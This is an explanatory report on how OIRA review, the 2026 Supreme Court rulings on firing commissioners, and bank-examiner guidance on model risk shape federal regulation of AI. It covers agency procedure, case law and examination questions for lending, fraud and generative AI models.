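### The rules that have gone through review

On 22 May 2025, OIRA finished its first review of an FCC rule since 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. The draft rule dealt with the private bodies that certify radio equipment. OIRA completed 450 reviews across all federal agencies in 2025.

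Ballotpedia's *Noteworthy federal agency rules* lists other examples from 2025, including the NRC's extension of how long reactor design certifications stay valid, the FDIC's policy statement on bank mergers, the FCC's review of licenses for undersea cables, and a FERC rule that puts expiry dates on existing regulations. None is mainly about AI. The bank merger statement shows that review can cover policy statements as well as binding rules.

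OIRA's public list of drafts under review, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), is a more systematic record. The 19 July 2026 edition lists eight drafts from three of the regulators discussed here, and the 21 May list has 17 from four of them.

| Regulator | Drafts on 21 May 2026 | Drafts on 19 July 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | 9 | 5 | Reactor licensing, radiation protection, fees |
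| FCC | 4 | 2 | Undersea cables, children's use of screens, ultrawideband devices |
| SEC | 3 | 1 | Crypto assets, repeal of climate disclosure rules |
| OCC | 1 | 0 | Money-laundering controls for stablecoin issuers |

Five drafts appear on both lists, so there were 20 different drafts. None has AI in its title, and neither list has an entry for the Federal Reserve, the FDIC or the CFTC. The lists are snapshots, so they miss any draft that arrived and left between the two dates. They also give only titles, since OIRA keeps the text private during review, so a rule on another subject could contain a provision on AI.

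The FCC's draft on removing barriers to wireline networks may be such a case. In 2025, the commission asked in the same proceeding whether it should override state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and two other organizations objected that Congress had given the FCC no power to do so. OIRA received the draft on 21 April 2026 and no longer had it on 19 July, but it is unclear from the title whether the draft still included the question about state laws.

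Most drafts moved fairly quickly, and 12 of the 17 on the May list had left it 59 days later. But three of the eight on the July list had already waited more than 90 days: the SEC's crypto rule (121 days), an FCC proposal on navigation technology (139 days), and an NRC rule on credit ratings (314 days). The 90-day limit is therefore a presumption, and OIRA can take much longer with a rule on a new or disputed technology.

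### What review cannot do

OIRA can stop or reshape a rule, but it cannot make a commission write one. The closest it can come is to send a "prompt letter" about a subject it thinks deserves an agency's attention. Clark described this as a suggestion, and the agency can decline it.

The Trump administration used other instruments to get independent agencies to start new work. The NRC has the most entries on both lists largely because of a separate order Trump signed in May 2025. That order gave the agency nine months to propose a complete revision of its regulations and 18 months to finish, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. FERC says its work on connecting data centers to the grid began in October 2025, when the energy secretary used a 1977 statute to send it a proposal. The R Street Institute's *Large Loads May Get New Grid Hookup Rules*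 notes that FERC had to act on the proposal but did not have to adopt it. FERC had rejected an earlier one in 2018.

Much of what regulators do never becomes a draft rule. Clark's guidance excludes formal decisions in individual cases, so the SEC can penalize a broker for misusing AI without consulting OIRA. A bank examiner's findings about one bank's lending model also fall outside review because they do not apply generally. Such penalties and findings are often the fastest ways to deal with a faulty AI system, and OIRA does not delay or encourage them.

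Clark counted public guidance as a regulatory action if it applies generally and is meant to affect what companies do, so OIRA can review it when it is significant. Internal instructions to an agency's own staff are exempt unless the agency intends them to have a substantial effect on companies. This distinction can be hard to apply in bank supervision. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the OCC and FDIC also adopted, sets out how banks should manage their models but states that it creates no enforceable standards. It looks like reviewable guidance under Clark's definition, but the instructions that tell examiners how to use it might not be.

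Other policies from 2025 make OIRA review a bigger obstacle to adding AI safeguards than to removing them. Trump had ordered agencies to eliminate ten existing regulations for each new one, and Clark confirmed that this applies to independent agencies unless a statute exempts or prohibits it. In October 2025, Clark promised to review deregulatory actions within 28 days, or 14 days if the agency considered the existing rule plainly unlawful. The previous maximum was 120 days (the usual 90 plus an extension). Susan Dudley, a former OIRA administrator who directs the GW Regulatory Studies Center, feared that the shorter deadlines would weaken analysis, coordination between agencies and accountability.

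The SEC's hypothetical testing rule would therefore go through a full review, and the SEC would have to look for ten rules to repeal. The White House had also told agencies in January 2025 to reduce constraints on AI. OIRA's review of a proposal to repeal the rule later could take two weeks. A president who wanted more AI safeguards could reverse these priorities and use review to make the regulators' rules consistent, but would still depend on each commission to draft them.

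### Did the order change much?

Mark Christie, who chaired FERC when Trump signed the order, thought it changed little. There is a good case for this view at FERC, which sets much of its policy through orders on individual companies' filings. Most of those orders are outside OIRA review. The president already chose FERC's chair, and the agency had been reporting its planned rules to the White House for decades.

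Critics saw the order as an attack on the independence of the commissions. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that it sought to end the independence of at least 20 bodies, and that Trump's allies would have to approve all new regulations. The approval claim overstates the review, because an agency can publish a rule without further clearance once OIRA finds it not significant. The critics have a stronger case against the order as a whole, because OMB's control over spending and the binding legal opinions can affect enforcement and litigation as well as rules.

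FERC's later conduct supports the critics more than it supports Christie. By the end of 2025 it had issued the rule that puts expiry dates on 53 of its regulations, in response to another Trump order that required energy regulators to do so. That order controlled the commission more directly than OIRA review does, and the commission complied even though its members still had express protection from removal.

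The order's effect also depended on what would happen to a commissioner who refused to follow it. Executive Order 14215 sets no penalty and gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court. JD Supra's *Trump Administration Asserts Control Over Independent Agencies*, written before the Supreme Court ruled, noted that the administration was also claiming the power to fire commissioners at will. In 2025 a commissioner could argue that Congress had forbidden such a dismissal. The Court rejected that argument for the FTC in June 2026, so the president can now fire an FTC commissioner for refusing to send a draft to OIRA.

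## The 2026 Supreme Court rulings on firing commissioners

Two Supreme Court rulings of 29 June 2026 largely determine which regulators a president can fire for defying an executive order. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) held, 6–3, that the president may fire FTC commissioners at will. *Trump v. Cook* (2026) kept for-cause removal protection for Federal Reserve governors, 5–4. Most commissioners who resist a president's AI policy now risk dismissal, but getting the policy adopted is harder because the statutes still give the decision to the commission, and several commissions cannot act with fewer than three members.

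### From *Myers* to *Collins*

The Constitution gives the president and the Senate a joint role in appointing senior officials, but its only provision for removing them is impeachment. The First Congress faced the question of removal in 1789, when it created the first departments. James Madison argued that removal belonged to the executive power, which Congress had no right to reduce. The House replaced a clause that made the secretary of foreign affairs removable by the president with wording that assumed the president already had that power. Judges and historians call this the Decision of 1789, and they still disagree about what Congress decided.

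The Supreme Court relied on that episode in *Myers v. United States* (1926). An 1876 law required the Senate's consent before a president could fire a postmaster, and Woodrow Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without it. Myers sued for his pay, and the Court ruled against him. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that a president cannot execute the laws alone, so he must be able to remove "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible".

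Nine years later the Court limited *Myers* in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, in a one-line letter that gave no cause, although the statute required one. Humphrey died soon afterward, his executor sued for back pay, and the Court ruled unanimously for the estate. Justice George Sutherland wrote that the FTC aided Congress when it investigated and reported, and aided the courts when it recommended antitrust remedies. He reasoned that the commission therefore exercised "no part of the executive power", so Congress could restrict the president's reasons for firing its members.

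The Court moved away from that description in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). It upheld limits on firing an independent prosecutor but acknowledged that even the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now count as at least partly executive. Commissioners remained protected, even though the Court no longer accepted its original reason for protecting them.

The Court then began to strike down removal protections one type at a time. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), the SEC could remove members of the board that oversees public companies' auditors only for cause, and both sides assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court rejected this double layer of protection but left a single layer in place. In *Seila Law* (2020), it struck down the protection of the CFPB's single director. Chief Justice John Roberts still treated multimember expert commissions as an exception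 to the president's general removal power, and he suggested that Congress could fix the bureau's structure by turning it into a multimember commission.

*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the same reasoning to the single director of the FHFA, and it is the leading case on what happens to an agency's past decisions when a limit on firing its head is invalid. Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies under the agency's control, asked the Court to undo an arrangement that sent most of the companies' profits to the Treasury. The Court refused to treat the arrangement as void, because the officials who carried it out had held their posts lawfully despite the invalid limit on firing them. The shareholders could obtain a remedy only by showing that the limit itself had harmed them, for example because a court had stopped a president from firing the director.

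### Why the majority called the FTC executive

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump named a new FTC chair. The previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, which left two Republicans and two Democrats. In March the president fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, and a district judge ruled for her because *Humphrey's Executor* was still binding. The Supreme Court suspended the judge's order while it considered the case, so Slaughter was out of office when it ruled.

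Roberts, writing for the majority, found the FTC's for-cause clause unconstitutional because of the work that the commission does. He pointed to three of its powers:

- **Writing rules.** The FTC gives content to vague statutory terms such as "unfair or deceptive" and decides how websites must verify parents' consent before they collect children's data. Its rules have the force of law.
- **Deciding cases itself.** The commission investigates companies, hears charges in-house and issues orders. A company may have to obey an order, on pain of a fine, before the case reaches a court.
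- **Suing in federal court.** The commission chooses which remedies to seek on behalf of the United States. A case against Amazon produced a $2.5 billion judgment in 2025.

Roberts treated writing rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in court as executive power, and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. The judgment covers only the FTC, but the reasoning extends easily to other agencies. The SEC also writes rules, decides some cases in-house and sues in court. FERC and the NRC have the same three statutory grounds for removal as the FTC, and both write binding rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that dozens of agencies have similar clauses, which now appear to be "on precarious legal footing".

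Any protection from removal at the SEC, the CFTC, the FCC and the FDIC was only implied. In a footnote to *Cook*, Roberts undercut the argument that fixed terms imply such protection. He explained that without some limit on removal, a term's end date sets only a maximum time in office.

Slaughter argued that Congress had created agency after agency in reliance on the 1935 decision. Roberts answered that a commission independent of the president is still subject to politics because it tends to fall under the influence of Congress, and that Congress cannot gain a claim to executive power by holding it for a long time. He also addressed the argument that citizens and firms had planned around independent regulators, replying that the public has a greater interest in knowing whom to blame when officials use power badly. His reasoning is a fair answer to Congress if the power belonged to the president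 all along, but it does less to answer the firms, which stand to lose the predictability they had counted on.

Roberts left several questions for later cases. He did not define the outer limits of executive power because he thought the FTC fell clearly inside them, and he noted that some bodies only investigate and inform. He also left open the question of judges on non-Article III courts, such as the Tax Court, which Congress creates outside the regular judiciary. The Congressional Research Service adds that the ruling does not settle whether a president may directly fire officials whom agency leaders appoint. That question could matter for AI oversight, because a president with that power might also influence the people who run investigations and enforcement.

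Severability, the question of whether the rest of a statute survives when a court strikes down one clause, came up only in a footnote. Roberts wrote that in earlier cases the Court had struck down the removal clause and kept the agency. He told the dissenters that they could argue otherwise in a case that raised the point.

### Sotomayor's dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, disputed the majority's historical argument. The House in 1789 was debating whether the president needed the Senate's consent to fire an official, and no version of the bill dealt with whether Congress could restrict the reasons for a firing. She cited the legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash, who broadly supports the majority's view of the presidency but concluded that the Decision of 1789 did not deny Congress the power to set such restrictions. Roberts replied that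 the two questions are the same, because Congress cannot limit a power that the Constitution gives to the president. His reply assumes that the Constitution gives the president an unlimited power to fire officials, which is the point in dispute.

Sotomayor's argument from practice is also strong. Congress has limited the removal of commissioners since 1887, and presidents of both parties signed such laws. Apart from Roosevelt's, the government could cite almost no presidential objections after the 1800s. The majority relied on *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which struck down the legislative veto, a way for Congress to cancel executive decisions without passing a law. Congress had adopted nearly 300 of these vetoes over 50 years, and the Court gave that history little weight. Sotomayor answered that *Chadha* enforced explicit constitutional text on how Congress makes laws, whereas no text mentions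 a presidential power of removal.

She also thought presidents already had plenty of control, since they name the chair and influence the budget, and the FTC's priorities had shifted with each recent administration. In her view, at-will removal adds a little accountability but disables the other safeguards. A party cap means little if a president can fire everyone from the other party, and a seven-year term means little if it can end on any day. When she wrote, the FTC had only two commissioners left.

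The dissent is weaker on the limits of Congress's power. Roberts objected that if Congress may protect any official it reasonably chooses, it could put the Environmental Protection Agency and much of the Justice Department beyond the president's control. Sotomayor replied that Congress had not done so in 90 years, and that the Court could step in if a law kept a president from performing constitutional duties.

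The majority has a similar difficulty with the Federal Reserve. Sotomayor pointed out that Congress has let the Fed obtain civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks much like the enforcement power that made the FTC executive.

### Gorsuch's question about delegated power

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, thought Congress very possibly would not have given the commissions so much power had it known that presidents would control them. He reasoned that before *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a broad grant of power to a commission risked adding to the president's own power, and that Congress had less reason to worry about this afterward. His examples include the SEC's power to make rules that are "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the securities laws and the FCC's power to license broadcasters according to the public interest. Congress created both commissions in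 1934, while *Myers* was still the governing precedent, so its original grants to them support his argument less well than grants made after 1935. Gorsuch worried most about one president holding the powers of several commissions at once. A company out of favor with the White House might survive an FCC investigation but then face a hostile FTC rule and an SEC prosecution.

Congress will find it hard to take these powers back, because it granted them by simple majority but would need two-thirds of each house to override a president's veto. Gorsuch wants the courts to act instead, using existing doctrines. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing over its lawmaking power, and the major questions doctrine requires an agency that claims extraordinary power to point to clear wording in a statute. He would also move more disputes from the agencies' in-house proceedings to independent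 judges and juries.

No other justice joined this opinion, and in 2025 the Court upheld a broad delegation to the FCC over Gorsuch's dissent. If his view gained support, it would matter for AI because commissions mostly address AI under general wording that Congress wrote decades ago. A court that read this wording narrowly would create new gaps in the commissions' authority that firing commissioners would not close.

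### *Trump v. Cook* and the Federal Reserve

In August 2025, William Pulte, director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Board, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence. Less than half an hour later, President Trump posted that she must resign, and five days after that he announced that he was firing her for cause. No president had tried to fire a governor in the central bank's 111-year history. Cook, whose term runs to 2038, sued, and a district judge blocked the removal while the case continued. The government asked the Supreme Court to lift that order.

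Roberts refused, with the votes of Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters. The government had not contested the constitutionality of the Federal Reserve's removal clause, and only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that it was invalid. Roberts defended the clause by tracing a tradition of independent central banking that is older than the Constitution. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much paper money that the bills became almost worthless, so it chartered the Bank of North America to maintain a sound currency. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816. Private shareholders controlled the choice of directors at the first two banks and chose 20 of the 25 at the Second Bank. Alexander Hamilton had argued for private direction because even the suspicion of political manipulation would damage a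 public bank's credit.

Thomas objected that the First and Second Banks held no sovereign power and did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks, as the Federal Reserve does. He and Sotomayor criticize from opposite sides, but both criticisms suggest that the Federal Reserve would be hard to protect on the logic of *Slaughter* alone. The exception for the Federal Reserve rests on history and, for Kavanaugh, also on the fear that even brief uncertainty about its status could cause economic turmoil.

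Roberts limited the exception in a footnote. He upheld the Federal Reserve with its existing enforcement powers, but cautioned that the Court was not suggesting Congress could add regulatory powers only loosely connected with monetary policy. Congress therefore could not count on making a general AI regulator independent by placing it inside the Federal Reserve. The ruling's effect on the Board's current supervision of banks is a separate question.

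#### What counts as cause

The Federal Reserve Act allows the president to remove a governor "for cause" but does not define the term. The government argued that courts could not review the president's judgment. Even if they could, it argued, almost any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence would be enough, though a policy disagreement would not. Cook argued that the law recognized only inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance and ineligibility for the office as cause, so private conduct before her appointment did not count.

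The Supreme Court rejected both readings. Roberts set a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The key question is whether the charge shows that the governor is really unfit or the president simply wants a replacement more to his liking. Roberts did not decide whether the allegations against Cook met this threshold.

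#### Notice and a chance to respond

Cook won at this stage on procedure. In 1901 and 1903, the Court had recognized that an official with a fixed term and protection from removal must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Roberts presumed that Congress knew this rule when it created the Federal Reserve in 1913. The president therefore owed Cook some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. A written exchange could be enough, but a social media post demanding her resignation was not.

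The president may restart the removal process with proper notice, and a court could then review both the facts and the cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the ruling as upholding the constitutionality of the governors' protections. Kavanaugh stressed that the case did not settle whether the president could lawfully remove Cook. Members of the SEC or the FCC probably lack even this procedural protection, because their statutes set fixed terms but do not limit removal.

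### The difference between firing and directing

In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to remove commissioners and left the rest of the commissions' statutes in place. Those statutes give rulemaking and enforcement power to "the Commission". If a president signed a document that purported to be an SEC rule on AI, a company could argue that Congress gave rulemaking power only to the SEC's members.

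Taft recognized this distinction in *Myers*. He thought Congress might commit some decisions so specifically to one officer that the president could not overrule them, and that a president should not influence an executive tribunal's ruling in a particular case. But he thought the president could still fire the officer afterward because of the decision. Sotomayor cited an older example, in which President Thomas Jefferson wrote that he had "no right to interfere in the least" with the decisions of the Comptroller of the Treasury, an official without formal protection from removal.

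A president could use some of the language in *Slaughter* to argue that commissioners must obey presidential orders. Roberts wrote that officers like those at the FTC exercise "the President's power, not their own", and Gorsuch expects presidents, in effect, to exercise all of the commissions' powers. Executive Order 14215 already tells agency staff to follow the president's and the attorney general's reading of the law. The Court did not decide whether a president may issue such orders to commissioners, or what happens to a rule if commissioners disobey them.

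In practice, a threat of removal may have the same effect as an order, since a commissioner who wants to stay in office can vote as the president wishes. But that vote alone does not produce a lawful rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an agency to publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain its final decision. Courts can set aside a rule that is arbitrary or lacks support in the record, and the same requirements apply when an agency repeals a rule.

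A commission can take up a subject because the president wants it to, but its reasons for acting must fit its statute and the evidence. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match the evidence of how officials had made the decision. A commission that adopted an AI rule under threat and then invented a technical justification could lose in court for the same reason.

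### Five commissioners and one AI rule

Suppose a president wants a five-member commission to require safety tests for AI systems in its industry, but a majority of the members opposes the rule. The commission needs three members to take part in any decision, the quorum that the U.S. Code sets for the FCC, FERC and the NRC. The president can fire opponents immediately, but a replacement needs the Senate's consent. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which lets presidents fill many senior posts temporarily, does not cover members of these commissions.

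| Starting vote on the rule | After the president fires two opponents | After the president fires three opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 for, 3 against | 2 for, 1 against: the rule can pass | 2 for, 0 against: no quorum |
| 1 for, 4 against | 1 for, 2 against: the rule fails | 1 for, 1 against: no quorum |
| 0 for, 5 against | 0 for, 3 against: the rule fails | 0 for, 2 against: no quorum |

Firing two members gives the president a majority only if the commission was already closely divided. Even then, the last opponent is hard to remove, because firing that person too would leave only two supporters, who could not adopt the rule. They also could not issue licenses or decide other matters that need a vote of the full commission, unless the commission had lawfully delegated those decisions to staff. At FERC and the NRC, where three members must be present, the last opponent could block the rule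 by staying away from the meeting.

One confirmed replacement would break the deadlock. If the two supporters belonged to the president's party, a party cap of three would allow a third member from that party, and the commission could pass the rule without votes from the opposition party. The timing would depend on the Senate, and the commission would still have to collect comments, build a record and send the draft to OIRA.

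A president can stop an AI rule much more easily. If three members support it and two oppose it, firing one supporter produces a tie, and the rule fails. Firing commissioners therefore works better for creating an action gap than for closing one, at least until the Senate confirms new members.

Quorum rules differ, however. The FTC's rules define a quorum as a majority of the members in office, so it could keep working with two. The SEC normally needs three members, but its rules lower the number when fewer than three are in office. At these agencies, a president could fire all opponents and the remaining supporters could still act. This lends some support to Sotomayor's warning that a president might reduce a commission to a single chair.

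Before the ruling, a contributor to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, predicted that a victory for the president would alter the agencies' bipartisan structure and might threaten their ability to function. The bipartisan structure could change at any commission whose members lack protection from removal, while the threat to a commission's ability to function depends largely on its quorum rule.

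### Challenges to agency actions after *Slaughter*

Well before June 2026, companies were fighting regulators by arguing that legal limits on firing the regulators' officials were unconstitutional. They often used this argument against the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between employers, workers and unions. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Keeps Labor Board Case Frozen With Fifth Circuit Win* reports that SpaceX persuaded a federal appeals court in New Orleans to keep the board's case against it on hold. The court held that the protections against firing the board's in-house judges were unconstitutional and that those for its members probably were too.

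In *Harris v. Bessent* (2025), the D.C. Circuit appeals court also upheld the firings of Gwynne Wilcox of the NLRB and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025) explains that the judges thought both boards exercised the kind of executive power that makes protection from removal invalid. The full court refused to rehear the case in January 2026, and Wilcox took it to the Supreme Court.

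*Slaughter* makes it easier for a company to win the constitutional part of its challenge, but winning is less useful. Once a commissioner has no protection from removal, the company can no longer complain that the official judging its case is too independent of the president, so a court that strikes out the protection may let the case continue.

Two district court decisions about the NLRB point that way. According to Notice & Comment, the judge in *Aunt Bertha* cut out the invalid protections and left the rest of the labor statute intact, relying on a presumption in favor of keeping whatever can still operate as a law and on a provision in the statute that calls for severing invalid parts. That judge had concluded that even *Humphrey's Executor* did not protect the board's members. The judge in *Aimbridge* reached the same conclusion and noted that *Slaughter* had made any dispute about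 it moot.

Under *Collins*, a company that challenges an older decision because the commissioners were unconstitutionally protected from removal has to show that the protection affected the outcome. Suppose that a commission fined a broker in 2024 over its AI trading software, when both sides assumed that the commissioners had for-cause protection. The broker could now argue that the protection was unconstitutional, but that alone would not void the fine. It would also need evidence that, for example, the president had wanted to fire the commissioners responsible and believed that the law prevented it. Few companies are likely to have such evidence about one enforcement case.

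Challengers could gain more from a severability argument, because a court that could not separate the removal clause from the rest of a statute would have to strike down the agency's powers as well. The law firm Steptoe raises this possibility for FERC in *The Supreme Court Kicks Humphrey's to the Curb at End of Term*, reading the footnote in *Slaughter* as a suggestion that some removal clauses may not be severable. Roberts wrote more narrowly that the question was not before the Court and that the dissenters could raise it in another case.

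The precedents favor keeping the agencies. In *Seila Law*, seven justices agreed that the CFPB could continue without its director's protection from removal, although they disagreed about whether that protection was valid. A challenger to FERC would have to persuade a court that Congress would have preferred no energy regulator to one whose members the president can fire.

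## Bank regulators and the Federal Reserve exception

Four federal agencies supervise the country's banks and credit unions, and since June 2026 the president has probably been able to fire the leaders of three of them at will. The exception is the Federal Reserve, whose governors both set interest rates and supervise banks. *Trump v. Cook* left their for-cause protection in place for both jobs.

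This legal split explains little about how the agencies have handled AI so far. In April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC agreed to leave generative AI (which produces text or other content) and agentic AI (which carries out tasks on its own) out of their main guidance on models. The fourth agency, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), supervises credit unions, which are member-owned nonprofit lenders. Congress has not given it the power to examine the technology companies that sell AI to credit unions, and firing its board would not give it that power.

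### How examiners reach a bank's AI

No bank needs a federal license to use AI. Examiners come across it during ordinary examinations, which federal law requires every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. The Fed's examiners work for its twelve regional Reserve Banks, on the Board's behalf. For a 2025 study of AI in finance, the four agencies told GAO, the congressional auditor, that they typically review AI within broader examinations of safety and soundness (whether a bank runs itself prudently), information technology and legal compliance, according to Orrick's *GAO Report Reveals How Financial Institutions (And Their Regulators) Are Using AI* (2025). They also hold that existing laws apply to a bank whether or not it uses AI.

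Examiners can act most forcefully when a bank breaks a law or engages in an "unsafe or unsound" practice, either of which can lead to a binding order or a fine. Guidance has less force. Agencies use it to describe good practice, and examiners draw on it when deciding what to ask.

The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that in June 2026 OCC and Fed examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked whether a tool could reach or infer data beyond its authorized limits, whether the bank had a kill switch, and who had the authority to use it. The examiners were still gathering information and did not restrict particular uses.

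By October, three U.S. regulators, including the Fed, were asking banks more pointed questions about their use of advanced models, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese technology, had AI agents defending their networks, and could control increasingly autonomous systems.

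### The guidance on model risk, from 2011 to 2026

The Fed and the OCC issued joint guidance in April 2011 on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The Fed published its version as supervisory letter SR 11-7, and bankers still call the guidance by that name. The FDIC adopted it in June 2017.

All three agencies replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas of model testing, independent review and monitoring, but the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". They also promised that examiners would not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, although a bank can still face action if its poor handling of models breaks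 a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

The agencies also withdrew some older documents at the same time, including the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). An appendix to those instructions covered safety and compliance problems in credit scoring, which directly affects more borrowers than any other use of models.

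### What an examiner asks about a lending or fraud model

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets uses one AI model to score applicants for personal loans and another to flag suspicious card payments. Neither model generates text or acts on its own, so both fall within the 2026 guidance. An examiner following it would ask questions like these.

| Question | Lending model | Fraud model |
|---|---|---|
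| What is the model for, and is it in the bank's inventory? | Personal loans; using it for small businesses would need further analysis | Card payments; using it for wire transfers would need further analysis |
| How much depends on it? | The value of the loans it helps to decide | The number and value of the payments it screens |
| How did the bank test it before use? | On borrowers and years missing from its training data | On frauds more recent than its training data |
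| Who challenged it? | Experts independent of the builders, with enough standing to force a change | The same |
| Do its results match events? | Predicted defaults against actual defaults | Flagged payments against confirmed fraud |
| Does it still work? | After a rise in unemployment, for example | After criminals change their methods |
| If a vendor built it, what does the bank know? | Its design, development data and performance, even if the code is secret | The same |

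If a lending model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, the bank should expect about 40 defaults. If the defaults were independent, the number would usually fall between about 28 and 52. An examiner who saw 70 would ask whether the bank had noticed and what it had done. The model could still be sound, because a recession makes many borrowers default together.

Fraud models have a different problem, because fraud is so rare that a single accuracy figure is almost useless. If 1,000 out of a million payments are fraudulent, and a model flags 5,000 payments and catches 800 of the frauds, it finds 80% of the fraud, but 84% of the flagged payments are legitimate. The model classifies 99.56% of payments correctly, but one that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. An examiner therefore needs the number of missed frauds and the number of false alarms.

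Banks also get evidence about fraud sooner, because customers usually dispute a fraudulent payment within weeks, while a bad loan may take years to show up. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot fully check its model's refusals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act fills part of this gap by requiring lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, and a bank cannot avoid that duty by saying its model is too complicated to explain.

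### Where generative and agentic AI strain the method

The method works when a model produces an estimate that someone can later compare with events. The agencies define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates". Credit scoring fits that definition well, but a chatbot that writes letters to customers does not, and there is often no single correct letter to compare its output with.

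General-purpose models cause other difficulties. One model may summarize contracts, write code and answer customers, so the bank cannot test it for a single purpose. It may give different answers to the same question. The vendor may update it every few weeks, which can make the bank's tests out of date soon after staff finish them. The bank cannot easily judge whether the design is sound, since the developer rarely discloses its training data. With an agent, a mistake can become a payment or other action before anyone has read the output.

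In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Michelle Bowman (2026), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, gave the Fed's reasons for leaving these systems out. She said that supervisors had stretched the 2011 guidance beyond its original purpose and that novel technologies might need a different approach. But a few months earlier, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, had told the White House science office that the guidance was still an effective foundation as banks adopted AI, though the group wanted clarifications.

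Bowman's argument is partly reasonable, because a bank that had to revalidate a chatbot after every update might never use one. But the exclusion removed written guidance for the systems that banks understand least, and the agencies left each bank to apply its own risk management. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future". Meanwhile, examiners kept asking banks about these systems without published guidance on what counts as a good answer.

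The OCC filled some of that gap on its own on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "Super Intelligence". OCC (2026) tells examiners that a bank may rate a system's risk by the consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and how much authority the bank has given it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. For instance, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

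The OCC's framework distinguishes between a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, and a human on the loop, who watches the system and can step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may adapt older model-testing practices to systems that change often or give varying answers, and may treat an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit. The law firm stresses that the framework sets no enforceable standards. It covers only banks the OCC supervises.

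States, whose officials a president cannot fire, have gone further in some respects. State agencies supervise about 79% of U.S. banks, usually alongside a federal regulator. In September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts this warning with the approach of federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year.

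### Vendors, and the regulator that cannot examine them

Most banks buy AI instead of building it. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets the Fed, the FDIC and the OCC examine services that outside companies perform for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The agencies' joint guidance on vendors covers the whole relationship, from planning and background checks through the contract and monitoring to its end. For AI, this means a bank should ask how the vendor tested its model, get a contractual promise of notice before major changes, monitor the model's performance, and know how it would manage without the vendor. Examiners have been asking about this last point because a vendor could suffer a security breach.

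This advice is harder to follow when the AI is further down the supply chain. A bank may hire a call-center company that uses a software firm's assistant, which in turn runs on a developer's frontier model. Bankers call the software firm a fourth party and the developer a fifth party. The U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026), an account of a roundtable held in April, records complaints from firms that vendors may adopt AI tools without telling them and that fourth- and fifth-party risks are largely outside their control. Bowman said the same month that the agencies were simplifying the vendor guidance, which she considered vague, so that it would not stop banks from using new tools. Simpler guidance may help small banks, but it will not give them information about which AI tools their vendors use.

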